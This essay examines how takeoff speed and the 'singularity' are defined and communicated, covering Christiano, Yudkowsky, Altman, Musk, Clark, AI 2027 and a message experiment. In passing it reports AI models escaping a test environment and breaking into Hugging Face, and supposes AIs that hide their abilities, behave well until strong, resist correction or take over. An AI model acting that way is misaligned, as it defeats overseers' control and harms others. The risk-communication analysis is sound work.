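A pollster can ask about takeoff in plain words by saying where it starts and ends. People who warn or reassure the public about AI seldom do this. They talk about a "slow takeoff" or "the singularity", terms that specialists define in conflicting ways and whose meaning other readers have to guess. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected public misinformation about AI to peak at the worst possible time. Much of the confusion in 2025 and 2026 came from specialists' vocabulary and from the people running the AI companies.

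### A "slow" takeoff that is fast

In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People could check this definition against economic statistics. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so the economy would grow as much in one year as it now does in six.

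Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one, and that a slightly worse AI would still have an enormous effect. He therefore expected AI to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. His definition measures that earlier effect on the economy rather than how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, so a takeoff can be slow by his definition and fast by the older ones.

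In one invented case, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two years, while the economy grows at its usual rate until the end, when output doubles within months. In another, weaker AI doubles world output over four years, and a later system goes from human level to superintelligence in a day.

| Whose terms | Two years, no earlier boom | One day, after a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | soft | hard |
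| Bostrom, 2014 | moderate | fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | slow | fast |
| Christiano, 2018 | fast | slow |

A newspaper reader who learns that an expert predicts a slow takeoff has no way to tell which of these the expert means.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the 2018 post in September 2021, in a long text chat. Yudkowsky thought economic output was the wrong thing to watch. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulators and bureaucracies would keep most of the useful earlier systems out of the economy. He also objected to Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress. He said people who expected slow takeoffs usually expected AI's large effects to come further in the future.

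Even the slow takeoff Christiano described would be quick. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, then perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. He also gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, about a one-in-three chance.

In 2024, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* asked people to stop using the word "slow". It warned that policymakers who were just starting to follow AI might hear the word and conclude that they had plenty of time. The essay proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and accepted "soft" and "hard" as an alternative. Readers suggested at least ten other pairs.

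The best replies rejected the idea of using a pair of terms. One commenter pointed out that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months and others only if it lasts more than ten years. They preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them. Another suggested putting the unit in the name, as in "a months-long takeoff". A third warned that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all sound as if ordinary people would have time to understand events and keep control of them, which may be false. That is a fair criticism of "gradual takeoff". The term is convenient in a long discussion that has defined it, but a short public warning should say "over several years" if that is what the speaker means.

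The choice of start and end points can greatly change the estimated speed of takeoff. Tom Davidson's forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it could do 100%, and gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. In the same forecast, the chance fell to about 30% when he counted only AI research tasks, because he expected AI to start automating those earlier. His takeoff ends when AI can do every cognitive task, so most of it happens before Bostrom's begins.

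### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Corporate leaders have used the vocabulary even more loosely. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. He did not explain what had taken off or what would count as the end.

Altman's essay is compatible with almost any speed of takeoff. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along one smooth curve, and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He also suggested that AI might let people do a decade's worth of research in a year, a tenfold acceleration, or in a month, a 120-fold one. If AI's ability would otherwise double once a year, ten doublings would take a year at the first speed and a month at the second, and few institutions that could adapt to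 the first speed could adapt to the second.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi accused Altman of trying to convince people that everything would be fine. Altman did mention serious safety problems, and his plan put solving them first. But he described the pace of progress in reassuring terms that the facts he gave do not support, because progress can be smooth and still too fast to manage.

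Fortune (2025) then added a detail that Altman had left out, telling readers he had written that humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". In his essay, Altman wrote that people were using AI tools to help them build better AI. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and said it was not the same as an AI updating its own code completely autonomously.

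A year later, he went further. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. News outlets had to explain the word, and they explained it differently:

- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which AI can improve itself.
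- Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* described AI overtaking human intelligence and then improving at a rate that people find hard to predict or control.
- Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described progress accelerating beyond reliable prediction or control, and did not require AI to be more intelligent than people.

Altman contradicts himself under Mint's definition, since the same article reports his forecast that AI would surpass people in most fields by 2030. Under the Khaleej Times definition, both claims could be true. The newspaper also told readers not to take his remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built human-level AI or a system that could improve itself endlessly. That was probably the most useful sentence in the coverage. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*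 reported that Altman saw an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which makes it hard to know what he thought had changed since 2025.

The timing encouraged readers to connect the singularity with the break-in. Fortune (2026) wrote that it was easy to see why Altman might have a point, and then described the break-in. The break-in is evidence that AI systems can do dangerous things their developers did not intend, but we can learn very little from it about how fast those systems are improving or whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

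Musk had been making the same claim since January, when, according to LaPresse (2026), he said that people had entered the singularity and that it was "a point of no return". At the end of that month, he called a social network for AI agents "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). By the summer, he was basing the claim on AI being "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, so this argument should at least specify which things AI does better than people.

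Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, also says that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had described humanity in May as being in the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculation. Without a shared definition of "singularity", nobody can tell whether Hassabis and Altman disagree about the state of AI or only about what the word means.

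Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and central bankers in Bangkok in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). In his newsletter, he more cautiously called it "the early stages" (Clark, *Import AI 477*, 2026).

Clark at least described a mechanism, in which better AI would help researchers make discoveries that lead to better technology and infrastructure, which would allow still better AI. He also gave a number, from an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which the American economy would grow from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43% in four years, or a little over 9% a year, and at that rate the economy would take almost eight years to double. This would be astonishing for a rich country, but it is only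 about half the growth rate Christiano required for a *slow* takeoff, although his definition concerns the whole world. Someone could therefore believe that the singularity has begun but that Christiano's slow takeoff has not.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus replied that the singularity had not arrived and that nobody really knew what the word meant. The second complaint is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the first, because denying that something has happened requires some definition of it. He also called Altman's 2025 essay self-contradictory and noted that it never defines its main term.

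Communicators can leave out the word "singularity" because it had three incompatible meanings in 2007, and people using it in 2026 have added more. If someone else uses it, it helps to ask what has started, how anyone could tell, and what is supposed to happen next.

### Should a warning begin with a hard takeoff?

Writers who explain AI risk in plainer words still have to choose which scenario to present first. A hard takeoff is appealing because it lets them quickly explain why people might not be able to learn from accidents with AI the way they usually do with other dangerous technologies.

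The takeoff speed a campaigner describes also affects what sort of help the audience will think is useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* explains that the faster a takeoff people expect, the more they should concentrate on solving the technical problems beforehand, while those who expect a slower one should put more effort into helping governments and companies respond as events unfold. A campaigner who describes a takeoff lasting an afternoon and asks for a treaty to govern it therefore has to explain that the treaty must be in place before the takeoff starts.

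One serious disadvantage of opening with the hard takeoff, though, is that it sounds like fiction. A commenter on the 2024 essay about "slow" takeoff recalled meeting many people who dismissed Yudkowsky's view as silly and "sci-fi" and recommended Christiano's as the sensible one. The commenter had told them that Christiano's version resembled the Industrial Revolution at 100 times the speed, which would mean 18 months if that revolution lasted 150 years. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that even interested listeners may judge a scenario by its tone before they look at the numbers. Mint and Știrile ProTV both used *The Terminator* to explain Altman's remark, so the association with films has lasted well beyond the 2014 coverage.

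The other disadvantage of the hard-takeoff argument is that ordinary progress seems to refute it. To someone who has learned that AI is dangerous because it will suddenly explode, each year of substantial progress without an explosion will look like evidence that the danger was imaginary. Altman's observation that the world is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" appeals to this feeling. But several of the dangers Bostrom described, such as an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to, do not require a fast takeoff, and a case based entirely on speed leaves them out.

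Missed predictions do similar damage. Electrek (2026) listed Musk's predictions that human-level AI would arrive by 2025 and then by 2026, and treated his talk of the singularity as another such prediction. Few readers will distinguish the arrival date from the speed of takeoff if the speaker has not done so.

Leading with a gradual takeoff also has a drawback, because it invites people to relax. A takeoff lasting years helps only if people use the time to notice what is happening and act. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that they would, citing the pandemic, when rich countries that had vaccinated most of their own people did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The example is fair but incomplete, since governments did impose drastic measures within weeks of the first outbreaks. Yudkowsky also thought an AI might conceal its abilities, so that progress would look slow to outsiders until it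 became fast.

It is better to open with the concern that hard and gradual takeoff share, which is that developers may build systems they cannot correct or switch off, and don't yet know how to prevent this reliably. Speed can come second, as something that makes the problem worse by an unknown amount. This order is accurate whichever side is right about takeoff, and it gives listeners who reject the hard version a reason to care. It is less dramatic, and the speaker has to explain why a system might resist correction, which takes longer than describing a sudden catastrophe.

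### Speed in two popular accounts of 2025

Two widely discussed works of 2025 handled this choice differently. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online that April, is a scenario with dates. AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027, takes over a growing share of the research at a leading company, and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate because it lasts months, though Christiano would call it fast, since the economy has no time to double first.

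AI 2027 gave specific dates, which made its scenario vivid and easy to check. It also put the year in its title, and much of the criticism focused on the timing. The blogger titotal, for instance, wrote a long attack on the model behind the arrival date. Its authors had said that 2027 was not a confident prediction and that some of them expected things to take longer, but the title left that out. A reader who sees 2028 arrive without a superintelligence may discard the account of how AI research could speed itself up, even though that account might still be correct.

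Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took nearly the opposite approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. They argued that the outcome is easier to predict than how it will come about, just as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. They presented their one story of an AI escaping and taking over as an illustration, so their central claim includes no estimate of how long the process would take.

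Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that it does, and that the book did little to defend the idea of such a jump. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can study each system before they build the next. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that the argument did not need a sudden jump. He has a point, since careful study of a weak system may not show how a strong one will behave. But attentive readers will ask Collier's question, and after seventeen years of debate about foom, the book could have given it more space. Because the main claim leaves out speed, a missed date would not discredit it, but readers still need to know why gradual progress would not protect them.

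### What message experiments have tested

All this advice rests on reasoning and anecdotes, but there is some experimental evidence on a related question. Critics have often said that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

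The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement (2025), Hoes said discussing long-term risks did not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". Gilardi thought public debate needed to address both.

This is good evidence against the common objection that discussing superintelligence crowds out other concerns, and it should reassure anyone who avoids the subject for that reason. However, the study concerns individual readers, who can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold two hearings at once. It does not rule out competition for legislators' time or charities' money.

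Hoes and Gilardi did not vary takeoff speed, so their results don't show whether readers find "within days" more frightening or less believable than "within several years", or whether they understand either phrase. Their headlines also gave people much less to think about than Urban's essay or a book would. Pollsters have not asked the public how long a takeoff would last, so nobody knows what belief communicators would have to correct.

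Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment using six versions of one warning. The warning would say that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days, in a few years, or at an unstated speed, each with or without a sentence on why mistakes might be permanent. Participants would then say how long they thought the change would take, how believable they found the warning, and what they wanted governments to do. With 10,800 participants, each version would have 1,800 readers, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between any two versions.

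The most informative step would come a month later, when the researchers would show everyone the same news report about an AI that had improved steadily, with no sudden jump, and ask again whether the danger was real. If belief in the danger fell most among people who had read the "days" version, that would be some evidence for the worry that gradual progress will seem to refute the whole risk. If it fell equally in every group, communicators could set that worry aside and choose the version people understood best.

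### One warning, rewritten

The ABC News report on Altman contains a typical short warning that AI can now improve itself, "unleashing rapid progress that may prove difficult to fully control". The warning is clear and would give readers roughly the right kind of worry, but it leaves out most of what matters about a takeoff.

| What a reader needs | What the sentence gives |
|---|---|
| Start | AI "can improve itself", with or without human help |
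| End | nothing |
| Duration | "rapid" |
| Number of actors | nothing |
| Confidence | "may", which applies only to control |
| Early signs | nothing |

A fuller version might read:

> Suppose AI becomes able to do most jobs as well as a typical person. It could then help design its own successors, until AI was far better than anyone at most jobs. That would probably take years or decades, but it might take months, and some researchers think it could take days. Several companies would probably make this progress at once, but a faster change would make it easier for one to pull far ahead. Nobody knows which will happen. In a survey of 170 experts, the typical answer was a 10% chance that this change would take two years or less, and a 75% chance that it would take 30 years or less. One early sign would be AI companies making discoveries much faster without hiring more people. Another would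 be each big improvement arriving sooner than the last. We might not be able to undo a serious mistake, so we should learn how to control these systems before we see those signs.

The percentages come from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, and the start and end points match those in their question. Later surveys used a different starting point, so their figures would not fit this wording. A careful writer would give the survey's date if there were room, and would replace the figures when someone repeats the question.

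"Probably take years or decades" is a judgement. It fits the survey and recent rough estimates of how much AI progress speeds up further AI research, which suggest years more than hours. The sentence about several companies has the least evidence behind it, since it mainly describes the industry as it is now. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would want to present the single-winner scenario first, and could do so honestly by saying that this was their own opinion.

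The starting point for measuring takeoff can also change with the audience. One commenter on the 2024 essay preferred to measure from when senior officials realise what is coming to when AI systems working together could take over the world. That interval is more useful to a minister than the one in the survey, because it is the time in which a government could do something new. It is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how alert the officials are.

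At about 170 words, the new version is too long for a headline or a television interview. A speaker with ten seconds could say, "AI could go from matching us to far surpassing us within a few years, or possibly much faster, and we might not be able to correct our mistakes." This leaves out the survey, the companies and the signs, but keeps the starting point, the end point and an uncertain estimate of the time between them.

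When there is time to add something back, the early signs are the most worthwhile part, because people can check the warning against events. If AI research at several companies doubled in speed and then doubled again in half the time, that would be strong evidence that a takeoff was near or under way. The absence of such signs would be only weak evidence of safety, because companies can keep their results private, a capable AI might hide what it can do, and the hard takeoff that Vinge described would come without warning.
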